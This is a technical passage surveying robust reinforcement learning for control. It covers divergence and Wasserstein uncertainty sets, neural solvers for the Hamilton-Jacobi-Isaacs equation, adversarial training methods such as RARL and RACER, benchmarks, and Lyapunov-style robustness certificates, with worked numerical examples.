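The first three compare how likely each outcome is under the two distributions, regardless of how close the outcomes are to each other. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the noise shrinks to 0.001, the Kullback-Leibler divergence rises to 1,250, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 0.05.

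A designer could choose a radius of 12.5 to include the push. But the adversary could then also make any event certain if its nominal probability is at least e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. If the simulator includes a motor failure that rare, the adversary could cause it at every step. A policy optimal against such an adversary might not attempt the task, or might protect against the wrong danger.

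Without noise, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets of any finite radius contain only the original deterministic transition, so the robust problem is identical to the ordinary one. A total variation set with a fail state allows only one change, which is failure with probability ρ. The worst expected next value is then (1 − ρ)v(s′), which has the same effect as a smaller discount factor.

The pole-balancing task is a clear example because its dynamics are deterministic and it gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. With a smaller discount factor, the policy that keeps the pole up longer still has the higher value. Two controllers that both balance the pole for the whole episode have the same robust value, even if one keeps it upright and the other lets it swing almost to the limit. The exact robust objective therefore has the same best policies as the ordinary one for every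 ρ below 1. The neural version's better results with changed poles must come from how it trains, not from a different ranking of policies.

### Measuring how far the state moves

A Wasserstein set matches the physics of a push more closely, because a small force usually moves the next state only a short distance. If the value v changes by at most L per unit of distance, then switching from the nominal distribution to any other within Wasserstein distance ρ lowers the expected value by at most Lρ. With L = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1, however little noise the simulator has. But L can be very large near the limit of what the motor can recover from. If it can recover a pendulum from one angle but not from a slightly larger one, the value drops sharply between the two.

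The exact worst case also has a dual form:

max over λ ≥ 0 of ( E[ min over y of ( v(y) + λ‖y − s′‖ ) ] − λρ ).

The expectation again uses only nominal next states s′, but the inner minimum needs the value at every nearby state y. The earlier formula needed v only at states in the data. A network can estimate the value at an unvisited y, but there are no data to check it against. A Wasserstein version of the regret proof would therefore need another way to control errors at unvisited states, such as a known limit on how fast the true values can change.

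The robust natural actor-critic that Ruida Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses a related idea. Its critic estimates the worst-case value of the current policy, and its actor improves the policy by natural-gradient steps. One of its uncertainty sets uses an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any test function in a chosen class. Taking all functions with slope at most 1 gives the Wasserstein distance. If the test functions and the values are linear in the same features, the worst-case average value is the nominal average minus a penalty proportional to the size of the value function's weights.

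This penalty needs no extra simulation and doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. But a penalty with the same radius everywhere lowers the targets of all actions equally, so it may leave their ranking unchanged, like Panaganti and Kalathil's fixed-radius perturbations. The method's convergence theorem for general function classes is the one Mandal and colleagues list, and force disturbances violate the theorem's limit on the disturbed transitions.

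In a simulator, an engineer can avoid the uncertainty set by applying the pushes directly. The disturbance is then the second player's action, as in RARL, and the data include the states the pushes lead to. Zhou and Wei cite 2022 work by Baihe Huang and colleagues and by Jin, Liu and Yu on this kind of game, a zero-sum Markov game with known players and a rich function class. The regret bounds grow like √K and require completeness under the minimax update and a low dimension. The learner must still solve the optimization over the function class. This approach fits RARL's setting better than the divergence sets do, but it covers only the pushes that the designer lets the adversary apply.

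## Continuous time: solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with neural networks

Worst-case values satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation. An engineer who knows a system's equations of motion can therefore train a neural network to satisfy that equation instead of estimating the values from simulated runs. This approach handles forces on continuous states directly and needs no uncertainty set. Convergence proofs exist, but they require smoothness and noise that robots often lack.

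### From a short time step to an equation

Suppose the state moves according to

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u + C(x)w,

where a(x) is the drift, meaning the motion without any input. Cost accrues at the rate q(x) + uᵀRu − g²‖w‖², where q(x) penalizes deviations from the target. Let V(x) be the total cost from state x when both players play optimally. Over a short time h, the players pay h times the cost rate and arrive at x + hẋ, so

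V(x) = min over u of max over w of ( h [q + uᵀRu − g²‖w‖²] + V(x + hẋ) ).

If V is smooth, V(x + hẋ) is approximately V(x) + h ∇V(x)·ẋ, where ∇V is the list of slopes of V. Subtracting V(x) and dividing by h gives the HJI equation:

0 = min over u of max over w of ( q + uᵀRu − g²‖w‖² + ∇V·(a + Bu + Cw) ).

The first three terms together are the cost that accrues now, and under optimal play they cancel the last term, which is the rate at which the remaining cost changes.

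No term contains both u and w, so the order of moves does not matter. The best choices are

u = −½R⁻¹Bᵀ∇V and w = Cᵀ∇V / (2g²).

The controller pushes the state down the slope of V and the disturbance pushes it up. Luo, Wu and Huang (2013) restate in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design* that, under an observability condition, this controller meets the gain bound g if V is continuously differentiable, solves the equation, is never negative and is zero at the target.

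For a linear system, V is again xᵀPx, so its slope is 2Px and the HJI equation becomes a Riccati equation for P. For example, if ẋ = x + u + w, the cost is x² + u² and g = 2, the Riccati equation is 2P + 1 − ¾P² = 0, with roots of about 3.10 and −0.43. The positive root gives the controller u = −3.10x, and the state decays even under the worst disturbance. Non-linear systems generally have no such formula.

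### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a slope everywhere, which can fail even in simple problems. Suppose a vehicle must leave a corridor that runs from x = −1 to x = 1 as soon as possible. It can drive at speed 1, and the wind can push it at speed ½. Against the worst wind it moves at speed ½, so it needs time V(x) = 2(1 − |x|) to leave. The HJI equation reduces to |V′| = 2, which holds everywhere except at x = 0, where the graph of V has a corner and therefore no slope. A policy that chooses its direction from the slope is undefined there. A hanging pendulum that can swing up equally well on either side has the same problem.

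If we ignore the kinks, the equation has many solutions. One of them rises from 0 at each end to 1 at x = ±½ and falls back to 0 in the middle. Its slope is ±2 except at three points, but it implies that a vehicle in the middle leaves instantly.

Crandall and Lions introduced viscosity solutions in 1983 to select the right function. For |V′| = 2, their definition requires any smooth curve that touches V from above to have a slope of size at most 2 where they touch, and any that touches from below to have a slope of size at least 2. The roof qualifies because a flat curve can touch its ridge only from above, where a slope of 0 is allowed. A flat curve touches the other function's central valley from below, so that function is not a viscosity solution.

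The name comes from adding noise, which acts on V as viscosity acts on a fluid. Noise of strength σ adds the term ½σ²V″ to the equation and rounds the ridge. At σ = 0.1, the slope changes from about 1.9 to −1.9 over a distance of 0.06. As σ goes to zero, the rounded solutions approach the roof.

Noise rounds the ridge, so the slope V′ exists there, but the policy is still discontinuous because the vehicle switches between full speed left and full speed right at the middle. Adding a penalty of u² on the speed u makes the best speed −½V′, up to the speed limit. Each slope then determines one action, and the speed passes smoothly through zero.

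### Policy iteration and its starting point

The HJI equation is hard to solve because optimizing over u and w introduces squares of the slopes of V. If both players' rules are fixed, the equation is linear in V. Policy iteration solves this linear equation for the current rules, computes new rules from the slopes of V, and repeats.

Older versions have two loops and let the adversary's rule converge before the controller changes. Luo and Wu proposed updating both rules in every round, much like Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's joint scheme for tables, and proved that this is Newton's method applied to the HJI equation. Newton's method converges quickly near a solution, but from a poor starting point it can converge to the wrong one. In the linear example above, each round replaces P by (1 + ¾P²)/(1.5P − 2). Starting from P = 2 gives 4, 3.25 and 3.10, while starting from P = 0 gives −0.5 and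 then −0.43, the negative root, whose controller pushes the state away from zero.

In *On the Convergence of the Policy Iteration for Infinite-Horizon Nonlinear Optimal Control*, Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk (2025) point out two further difficulties that non-linear systems raise even without an adversary. If a controller is merely continuous, its value function may have a derivative only along the direction of motion, but the update needs derivatives in every direction. The new controller may also drive the system out of the region where V was computed.

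Ehring and colleagues show that both problems disappear if the dynamics and costs are infinitely smooth and the first controller is smooth and stabilizing. Every later controller is then smooth too, and the computation can continue on a smaller region of the form V(x) < c, which the system never leaves because V falls along its path. They also report that several later papers misquoted the original convergence theorems as proving differentiability, when the theorems assumed it, so the later proofs are incomplete. With a disturbance, however, V can rise while the adversary incurs its penalty, so the system may leave the region.

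### Learning the value from recorded data

Control engineers call these learning methods adaptive dynamic programming. The version by Luo and colleagues does not require the drift a(x). Over a short interval, the decrease in V along a recorded run equals the cost under the rules being evaluated, plus a correction for the inputs that actually acted on the system, so the data can come from any inputs. Computing the correction requires B(x), C(x) and a measurement of the disturbance, but the disturbance does not have to be controlled.

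They represent V as a weighted sum of fixed functions and find the weights by least squares. They call this a neural network, but it is linear in its weights, so each round avoids the difficulties of training a deep network. They prove that enough rounds and enough functions achieve any desired accuracy, assuming that each linear equation has a suitable solution and that the functions can approximate both V and its slopes. The theorem gives no error bound for a given number of functions. The first V must also lie near the solution, and they say choosing it is a matter of experience.

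They first tested the method on a linear model of an F-16 aircraft with three state variables. Starting from zero weights and using 100 samples, it reached the Riccati solution in five rounds. Zero weights were a safe starting point because the model is stable without control, as its matrix shows.

The second test used 20 polynomials for a non-linear cart with a rotor. The weights settled by the third round. Under the one fading disturbance tested, the measured gain was 3.70, below the bound of 6. However, the published weights give V = −0.46x₃² when only the rotor's angle x₃ differs from zero. The gain theorem requires V to be non-negative, so it does not guarantee the bound for this controller.

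### Robust fitted value iteration

*Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) uses a deep network for V. Here V represents reward instead of cost, so the controller pushes the state toward higher V and the adversary pushes it toward lower V. In each round, the algorithm simulates a short run from each of many states to compute robust targets, then fits the network to them.

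The method needs no adversary network. For a disturbance that acts directly on the state and has size at most wₘₐₓ, the worst choice is

w = −wₘₐₓ ∇V / ‖∇V‖.

The controller's action has a similar formula because the known dynamics are control-affine, which means that the state may enter in any way but the action enters only through B(x)u. With such dynamics and a strictly convex effort cost, each slope has exactly one best action. With other dynamics, the algorithm might have to search for the best action at every state.

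The four theorems in the main text derive such formulas for disturbances of the state, action, observation and model parameters. They don't prove that the fitting rounds converge. The formula for w is undefined where the slope is zero, which includes the target if V is smooth. The theorem for model errors assumes that changing a parameter barely changes B, but in the pendulum from the first section, a 15 per cent heavier weight reduces the effect of the motor by 13 per cent. During training, Lutter and colleagues vary the strength of the state, action and observation disturbances at random, so those disturbances are not always the worst allowed.

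They tested the controllers on a real cart-pole and a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm, and attached small weights to change the masses. The robust method had the best state reward across these changes, but it used larger actions. In the Furuta simulation with unchanged masses, its average state reward was −37.0, worse than the non-robust version's −22.3.

On the real Furuta pendulum, the robust controller chattered while balancing because small delays in the control loop made it switch rapidly between large actions. None of the adversaries modeled delays. A variant that trained only on states from its own recent runs failed to learn either task with the same disturbance limits, but succeeded with smaller limits.

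### A convergence theorem for policy iteration with noise

Yang, Gim and Kim (2026), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, combine policy iteration with physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. Such a network learns to satisfy an equation instead of fitting recorded data. The game ends at a fixed time T with a known terminal cost G(x), and noise moves the state throughout. With v(t, x) for the value at time t, f for the dynamics and c for the running cost, the HJI equation is

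∂v/∂t + max over w of min over u of ( c + ∇v·f ) + ½ tr(σσᵀD²v) = 0,

where D²v is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Fix both players' rules, which makes the equation linear.
2. Train a network to make the left-hand side, called the residual, small at randomly chosen times and states. The network has the form G(x) + (T − t)N(t, x), so it always matches the terminal cost exactly.
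3. Compute ∇v by automatic differentiation and solve the small minimax problem at each point to get the new rules.

The first theorem shows that if every linear equation is solved exactly, the values converge to the viscosity solution. The bound on the root-mean-square error, integrated over all states, is multiplied by 1/√2 each round. This contraction comes from the noise, rather than from the discount factor as it did for tables. A change in the rules affects the next value through the slopes, and noise smooths the value enough to limit those slopes. With a suitable weighting over time, the squared slopes of the difference between successive values shrink by at least half each round.

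The fixed end time also explains why updating both players at once does not make them cycle endlessly here. In a tabular problem with a last step, the first round of updates finds the right rules for that step, the second finds them for the step before, and so on. The continuous-time proof similarly gives more weight to times near the end.

The rate comes with a large constant. If λ is the smallest variance of the noise in any direction, the constant grows like e^(cT/λ), where this c is a fixed number. In the first test game below, the state moves at a speed of at most 1.1, λ = 0.01 and T = 1. Inserting these values into the published proof gives a factor of about e^887, which takes about 2,560 rounds to cancel. Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds and obtained small errors much sooner than this bound guarantees.

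The second theorem includes network error. After n rounds, the error is at most a constant times

(largest residual in any round so far) + (1/√2)ⁿ.

The theorem shows that if the residual is small when measured over all of space, the value error is small too. But training reduces the residual at sampled points in a bounded box, and no result shows that training makes the residual small. The theorem also gives no explicit bound on the worst-case cost of the resulting controller.

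### What the theorem assumes

Both theorems require known dynamics, with a drift and costs that are bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate with the state. Noise must act in every direction. The expression c + ∇v·f must be strongly convex in u and strongly concave in w for every possible slope ∇v. Since slopes can be arbitrarily large, the dynamics must be affine in both inputs, much as in Lutter and colleagues' method. This condition also requires a penalty on the disturbance, which RARL doesn't have.

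Taken literally, two of the assumptions contradict each other unless the players have no choice of action. The first, strong convexity of a fixed strength, means that at every state, some choice of actions has a running cost at least a fixed distance from zero. The second requires the square of the largest absolute cost at each state to have a finite integral over all of space, so this cost must shrink toward zero far from the origin. The proof uses the second assumption mainly to make the initial errors finite, so a weaker condition would probably suffice, such as requiring only the cost of doing nothing to shrink toward zero.

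The two test games also fall outside the theorem. In the first, a robot in the plane avoids a moving obstacle while a disturbance pushes it. The cost has no penalty on the disturbance, and the terminal cost is unbounded. In the second, a leader influences pairs of followers. The cost does not penalize either player's input, so the best inputs jump between their limits.

### Accuracy in the experiments

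In the obstacle game, the relative error against a fine-grid solution was roughly 0.1 per cent or less at the times tested. Relative error is the root-mean-square error divided by the size of the true value. For four other targets, mean errors at the start of the game were between 0.9 and 2.4 per cent. A network trained for a whole family of targets didn't need retraining for each one, but its errors were between 19 and 56 per cent.

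For the game with followers, Yang and colleagues compared policy iteration with direct training on the full HJI equation. The table shows errors at the start of the game, averaged over five runs.

| State variables | Policy iteration | Direct training | Time for policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07% | 1.43% | 47 minutes |
| 5 | 1.61% | 1.71% | 2.6 hours |
| 11 | 4.80% | 6.26% | 23.3 hours |

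Direct training took almost as long as policy iteration. According to the abstract, policy iteration "consistently outperforms" direct training, but with 11 variables direct training had the lower mean error at three of the five time points tested before the end. The larger games have a reference solution because they split exactly into three-variable games. With correlated noise they don't split, so the comparison relies on how the plots look.

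Less noise also makes checking harder. At σ = 0.03, a reliable grid for three variables would take about 5,000 times as much computation as at σ = 0.1, so Yang and colleagues report errors only for σ = 0.1 and 0.07. None of the experiments measures the worst-case cost of a finished controller.

### A walking robot

Even the pendulum violates the assumption of noise in every direction. Its speed is exactly the rate at which its angle changes, so a random torque disturbs the angle only through the speed. The same holds for every joint of a robot. An engineer could add artificial noise to the positions, but this changes the problem, and the constant in the theorem grows without bound as the added noise shrinks to zero.

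Contacts break the smoothness assumption. In a rigid model, a foot's speed jumps when it lands. A simulator can replace the jump with a stiff spring, but a 1 kg foot that sinks 1 mm into ground with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre accelerates at 100 m/s². The exponent in the constant grows with the square of the largest rate of change, so raising that rate from 1.1 to 100 with the same λ and T multiplies the exponent by about 8,000. Between contacts, a robot's rigid-body equations are affine in the motor torques, so the control-affine assumption is easier to meet. During a contact, the foot may stick or slip depending on the torque, and a single affine formula doesn't cover both cases.

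Training also needs the equations of motion at every sampled state. If a simulator only returns the next state, training would need another way to estimate the drift. The two-legged walker has more state variables than any of these test games, and its walk has no natural end time.

The HJI equation also assumes that both players observe the full state. A robot that acts on camera images or joint sensors may not observe all of it. An image, for example, can leave speeds, masses and ground contact uncertain. The controller would then have to act on a probability distribution over states, and the equation would need a model of how each state produces sensor readings.

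## Judging one trained policy: attacks and certificates

An engineer can examine a trained policy even without a proof that training converges. The policy π is now fixed, so only the inner half of the robust problem remains, which is to find the smallest return J(π, ν) over all allowed adversaries ν. For a neural policy, this minimum usually has no formula, but we can bound it from above and below.

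Any single allowed adversary gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. If π collects 300 against some ν, its worst-case return is at most 300, because the worst adversary does at least as much damage as ν. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no allowed adversary can push the return below a stated number. A weak attack still gives a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the worst-case return, and anyone who mistakes it for the worst-case return will overestimate the policy's robustness.

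### A policy with bounds that can be worked out by hand

Take the system x⁺ = x + u + w, where x⁺ is the next state, and the policy u = −0.5x. Together they give

x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

Suppose the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the system starts at zero, the reward is −x² and γ = 0.9. An adversary that chooses −0.1 or 0.1 with equal probability at every step lowers the expected return to −0.116. A constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the state towards 0.2 and lowers the return to −0.306.

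The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 gives a lower bound. If x is inside it, the next state is at most 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so no allowed disturbance can move the state out. Every reward is therefore at least −0.04, and the return is at least −0.04/(1 − 0.9) = −0.4. The worst-case return thus lies between −0.4 and −0.306. It is in fact −0.306, because after t steps |x| can be at most 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which the constant push achieves. Testing only coin flips would have revealed less than half of the possible damage.

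The same system shows how to bound the gain from disturbance to state. Under white noise, which is independent from step to step, the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times that of w, so the system amplifies the noise by a factor of 1.155 in root-mean-square terms. It amplifies a constant push by a factor of 1.86 if the push lasts ten steps and 1.99 if it lasts a hundred. Longer pushes bring the factor arbitrarily close to 2.

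To prove that no disturbance exceeds 2, control engineers use a storage function, which measures how much disturbance energy the system is still holding. Here V(x) = 2x² works. Expanding the square gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) = 2(0.5x + w)² − 2x² = 4w² − x² − 2(w − 0.5x)².

The last term is never positive, so

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ 4w² − x².

When this inequality is summed over a run that starts at rest, the left-hand sides add up to the final value of V. That value is at least zero, so the sum of x² is at most 4 times the sum of w², and the gain is at most √4 = 2. The omitted term is zero when x = 2w, the state that a long constant push produces, so the attack's lower bound and the proof's upper bound are both 2.

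This is a dissipation inequality, and the bound it proves depends on the choice of V. For the same system, the best provable bound is 2.19 with V = 3x², but no finite bound can be proved with V = x². Failing to find a certificate is therefore not evidence that a policy is fragile.

### What the early experiments tested

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with the same optimizer but no adversary. Each policy had its own random seed, which sets the initial weights and the random choices during training. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy. On the two-legged walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. On the one-legged hopper and a swimming robot, the best ordinary policy was ahead by less than 2 per cent.

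They then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, which can find weaknesses that the old one missed. The RARL policies did better than the ordinary ones under these attacks, as they did with altered masses and frictions. However, the new adversaries pushed at the same points as the training adversaries, so only the RARL policies had been trained against that kind of force.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a simple way to expose a weak training adversary. They trained ten pairs of protagonists and adversaries from different seeds, letting the adversary change each action by up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum action. When they swapped the adversaries between pairs, protagonists that had scored well against their own adversaries scored very poorly. All the adversaries obeyed the same limits,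 so the high scores at the end of training were only loose upper bounds on the protagonists' worst-case scores.

To address this problem, Vinitsky and colleagues train several adversaries at once and draw one at random for each episode. Protagonists trained against three adversaries kept most of their return when they faced new adversaries. To check that the new adversaries weren't just weaker, they tested all policies on eight combinations of friction at different body parts that they had not used to tune the methods. The table shows average returns over ten seeds.

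| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Extra adversaries clearly helped on the hopper, but on the ant five did no better than one. A single adversary could even do slight harm. In the hopper tests used for tuning, protagonists trained against one averaged 1,094, compared with 1,182 for those trained without an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's adversaries may have worked better because a person had chosen where their forces acted.

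The last row of the table shows domain randomization, which varies the simulator's mass and friction during training instead of using an adversary. It did best on two robots and worst on HalfCheetah, where it did badly even across its training conditions. The policy had learned to do well at low friction and poorly at other values. A different friction range fixed the problem, so the result depended on a choice an engineer would have to make in advance.

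Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why several adversaries help. The population may approximate a randomized adversary that a single network with ordinary Gaussian noise can't represent, or a larger group may be more likely to contain a strong adversary. Adding adversaries doesn't always help, because they share a fixed number of simulated steps. On the hopper task, robustness rose with up to three adversaries and then generally declined.

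### Benchmarks

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have often tested their methods on their own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* addresses this with more than 60 tasks, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid with dexterous hands. Users can add random noise or a trained adversary, or change the robot's body or surroundings, and choose how often each disturbance occurs. They can apply disturbances during both training and testing, or only during testing.

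The benchmark's first experiments added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to HalfCheetah's observations or actions. A standard learning method's returns fell as the noise grew, and fell fastest when the method had trained without noise. A method designed to cope with changing dynamics also lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied for the ant, or when the hopper's torso and foot changed length. These results cover only the disturbances tested. The comparison included four robust methods, but not RARL.

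One experiment in the benchmark shows again that a policy's measured robustness depends on the attacker. A large language model received a description of the ant task along with the current state and reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. With the size of the noise limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, these attacks lowered the return more than uniform random noise from the same range, so testing with random noise alone would have made the policy look more robust. Because the attack falsifies observations, the experiment doesn't measure the policy's resistance to forces.

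The benchmark usually reports the return in the environment where the policy will run, which may include disturbances. The result is useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but it gives no lower bound on worst-case return.

### A RARL variant from September 2026

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* proposes RACER. A strong adversary may keep knocking the robot over, so that the protagonist learns little about walking. RACER therefore penalizes the adversary when the robot is already close to falling, for example when its torso is low. It also penalizes disagreement between the two networks that estimate each player's values.

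After training with five seeds per task, the experimenters froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation for RACER, RARL and QARL. QARL is an earlier method that gradually strengthens the adversary during training.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
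| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean score on every task, but five seeds are too few to establish most of these differences. On Walker-Run it leads RARL by 42 points, with a standard error of about 31. On Hopper-Stand the standard deviation is as large as the mean. All three methods score almost the same on Cartpole-Balance, where the adversary's force limit is very small, so that task can't be used to rank them.

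The comparison also lacks an important control, because the experimenters tested the standard method, trained without an adversary, only without an attacker. Its score of 261 on Walker-Run is therefore an undisturbed return, and the table can't show whether adversarial training helped under attack. The experimenters also chose the penalty coefficient that did best in a sweep over the same four tasks, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues kept their tuning and test conditions separate.

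The paper motivates its approach with a Nash equilibrium at which max-min and min-max are equal. It states this result for games with finitely many states and actions, but all four tasks have continuous states and actions. RACER's adversary also no longer receives exactly the negative of the protagonist's reward, so the two are not playing the zero-sum game in the theorem. These mismatches don't count against the experimental results, but they mean that the equilibrium doesn't explain those results.

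### Seeds, fixed disturbances and retrained attackers

These experiments use three kinds of repetition, and each measures something different. Repeating training with different seeds measures how reliably a method produces good policies. If one training run in twenty ends in a bad policy, five runs will all produce good policies 77 per cent of the time, and fifty runs about 8 per cent. This reliability matters when choosing a method, but an engineer deploys one policy, and the average over other seeds doesn't bound that policy's worst case.

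Testing a policy under a fixed list of disturbances, such as particular masses and frictions, measures its return under each one to any desired accuracy, given enough episodes. This may be all an engineer needs if the real machine is known to match one of the listed conditions. The tests do not cover conditions between or beyond those listed, and averaging the results can hide a condition in which the robot always falls.

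A retrained attacker searches for the worst case, so it usually gives a tighter upper bound than a fixed list, but the search can fail. In the scalar example, suppose the attacker applies a constant push c and adjusts it by gradient steps. The damage is proportional to c², so its slope at c = 0 is zero, and an attacker that starts there stays there. The resulting estimate would be a return of 0 instead of −0.306. Starting several attackers from different points and keeping the most damaging one reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

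The chosen attacker should then be tested against the policy in fresh episodes. Otherwise, it may look strong only because the episodes used to select it happened to go badly for the policy, and the average return in those episodes may even fall below the true worst case. In fresh episodes, the average return is an upper bound on the worst-case return, up to sampling error.

### Building a certificate into the policy

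No amount of testing gives a lower bound, because an untried disturbance may always do more damage. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, avoid the search by correcting the network's actions so that a proof applies to whatever it has learned. They consider systems of the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where the matrices are known and the disturbance may be any function of time, state and action within the bound.

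The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. Donti and colleagues take V(x) = xᵀPx and find P by convex optimization, together with a linear controller that makes V decrease. The worst disturbance at a given state has a simple formula, so V falls at least at the rate κ whatever w does if

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖ · ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −κ xᵀPx.

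At each state, the actions u that satisfy this inequality form a convex set. The set is never empty because it contains the linear controller's action. A final layer in the network replaces the proposed action with the nearest one in the set.

For example, let ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and κ = 1. At x = 1, the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the inequality becomes 2(1 + u + 0.5) ≤ −1, or u ≤ −2. The layer therefore leaves a network output of −3 unchanged and changes an output of −1.5 to −2.

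This proves stability for every state in the model, both during and after training, because even an untrained network can only output corrected actions. The layer is differentiable, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network with the correction in place. Donti and colleagues tested the method on several systems, including a cart-pole, a quadrotor and a small electricity grid. Policies from ordinary deep reinforcement learning were often unstable under disturbances. Policies trained with the correction layer remained stable under worst-case disturbances and performed better than the traditional robust controllers.

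The projection needs a suitable P, which exists only if one linear controller already stabilizes the whole family of models. This requirement is a bigger obstacle than the size of the system, because the computation for the projection grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. For a non-linear machine, the bound on w usually holds only within a certain range, as it did for the linearized pendulum. The bound also shrinks to zero as the state and action do, so it can represent an error in the mass or friction but not a steady wind. Donti and colleagues derive a separate version of the layer for the H-infinity criterion.

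### Inequalities on sampled states

Without a nearly linear model, one can train a second network to represent V along with the policy. Han and colleagues did this in 2019 for random systems with an H-infinity criterion, according to a review of earlier work by Donti and colleagues. A learner that doesn't know the equations of motion can check the Lyapunov condition only on sampled transitions, so it can only estimate whether the condition holds.

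Such an estimate can be precise. If 10,000 states drawn at random all satisfy the condition, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails on at most about 0.03 per cent of states drawn in the same way. But, as with average errors in value estimates, an adversary may be able to push the system into the states where the condition fails and keep it there.

Zhai and colleagues (2022) instead added a dissipation inequality to RARL as a constraint on training. The RACER paper credits this method with stability guarantees. As in the scalar example, such a guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every reachable state and for every allowed disturbance. Enforcing it only at the states visited during training makes the bound more likely to hold but doesn't prove it.

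Even small violations matter, because they add up. Suppose that a learned V in the scalar example satisfies the inequality only up to an error e at each step. Over T steps the proof then gives

Σx² ≤ 4Σw² + eT.

With e = 0.001, the extra term reaches 1 after a thousand steps and keeps growing. If the disturbance delivers little energy, this term can soon exceed the one the certificate was supposed to bound. An approximate V may still be a useful candidate, but someone has to check it over the whole region before it counts as a certificate.

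### Robust invariant sets and verified neural Lyapunov functions

A robust invariant set is a region that the state can't leave under any allowed disturbance, such as the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 in the scalar example. If every reward inside the region is at least m, the discounted return starting there is at least m/(1 − γ). For a non-linear system, one can look for a region of the form V(x) ≤ c where V decreases everywhere on the boundary, even under the worst disturbance.

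Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train V and a neural controller together and then prove this property. Their disturbance d acts through a known matrix G, and its size at state x is at most a known number ε(x). Under the controller, V changes at a rate of at most

∇V·f + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ ε(x),

where f is the motion without disturbance. The last term is the most that any allowed d can add. This rate must be negative throughout the region, except in a small ball around the target. A persistent disturbance keeps the state from settling exactly at the target, so the theorem promises instead that the state stays within a stated distance of it from some time on.

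Training encourages the condition on sampled states, and a separate program then proves it. The program covers the region with boxes and computes an upper bound on the rate in each one. For example, if a function equals −0.3 at the centre of an interval and its slope is never steeper than 2, it stays at or below −0.1 within a distance of 0.1 from the centre. If the bound for a box is negative, the program is finished with that box; otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces.

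Tighter bounds require fewer boxes. Wei and colleagues use networks with limited slopes, which also lets them calculate how sharply V can curve. On a cart-pole, their program proved in 0.35 seconds that V is positive away from the target, while dReal, a widely used solver, had not finished after an hour. Proving that V decreases is harder, and the table gives the time it took on a graphics processor when V had one hidden layer of 128 units.

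| System | State variables | Disturbance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction force of about 0.02 N | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | sideways acceleration up to 0.003 m/s² | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force up to 0.025 N | 9.5 hours |

These proofs cover every state in the verified region and every disturbance within the limit, not only those tried in simulation. On the pendulum, the region covers 72 per cent of the states considered, which include all angles and speeds up to 3 radians per second. The region for a standard linear controller covers 23 per cent, and the region for an earlier neural method covers 29 per cent. On the cart-pole, the verified region covers only 5.4 per cent of a much smaller box of states, though this is still more than the linear controller's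 0.19 per cent.

The disturbances in the larger systems are tiny. The force on an arm whose links weigh 4 kilograms in total is 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams. RARL's adversaries, by contrast, are meant to destabilize the robot. The inequality would be harder to satisfy for larger disturbances, so these results don't show that a certificate would exist for them.

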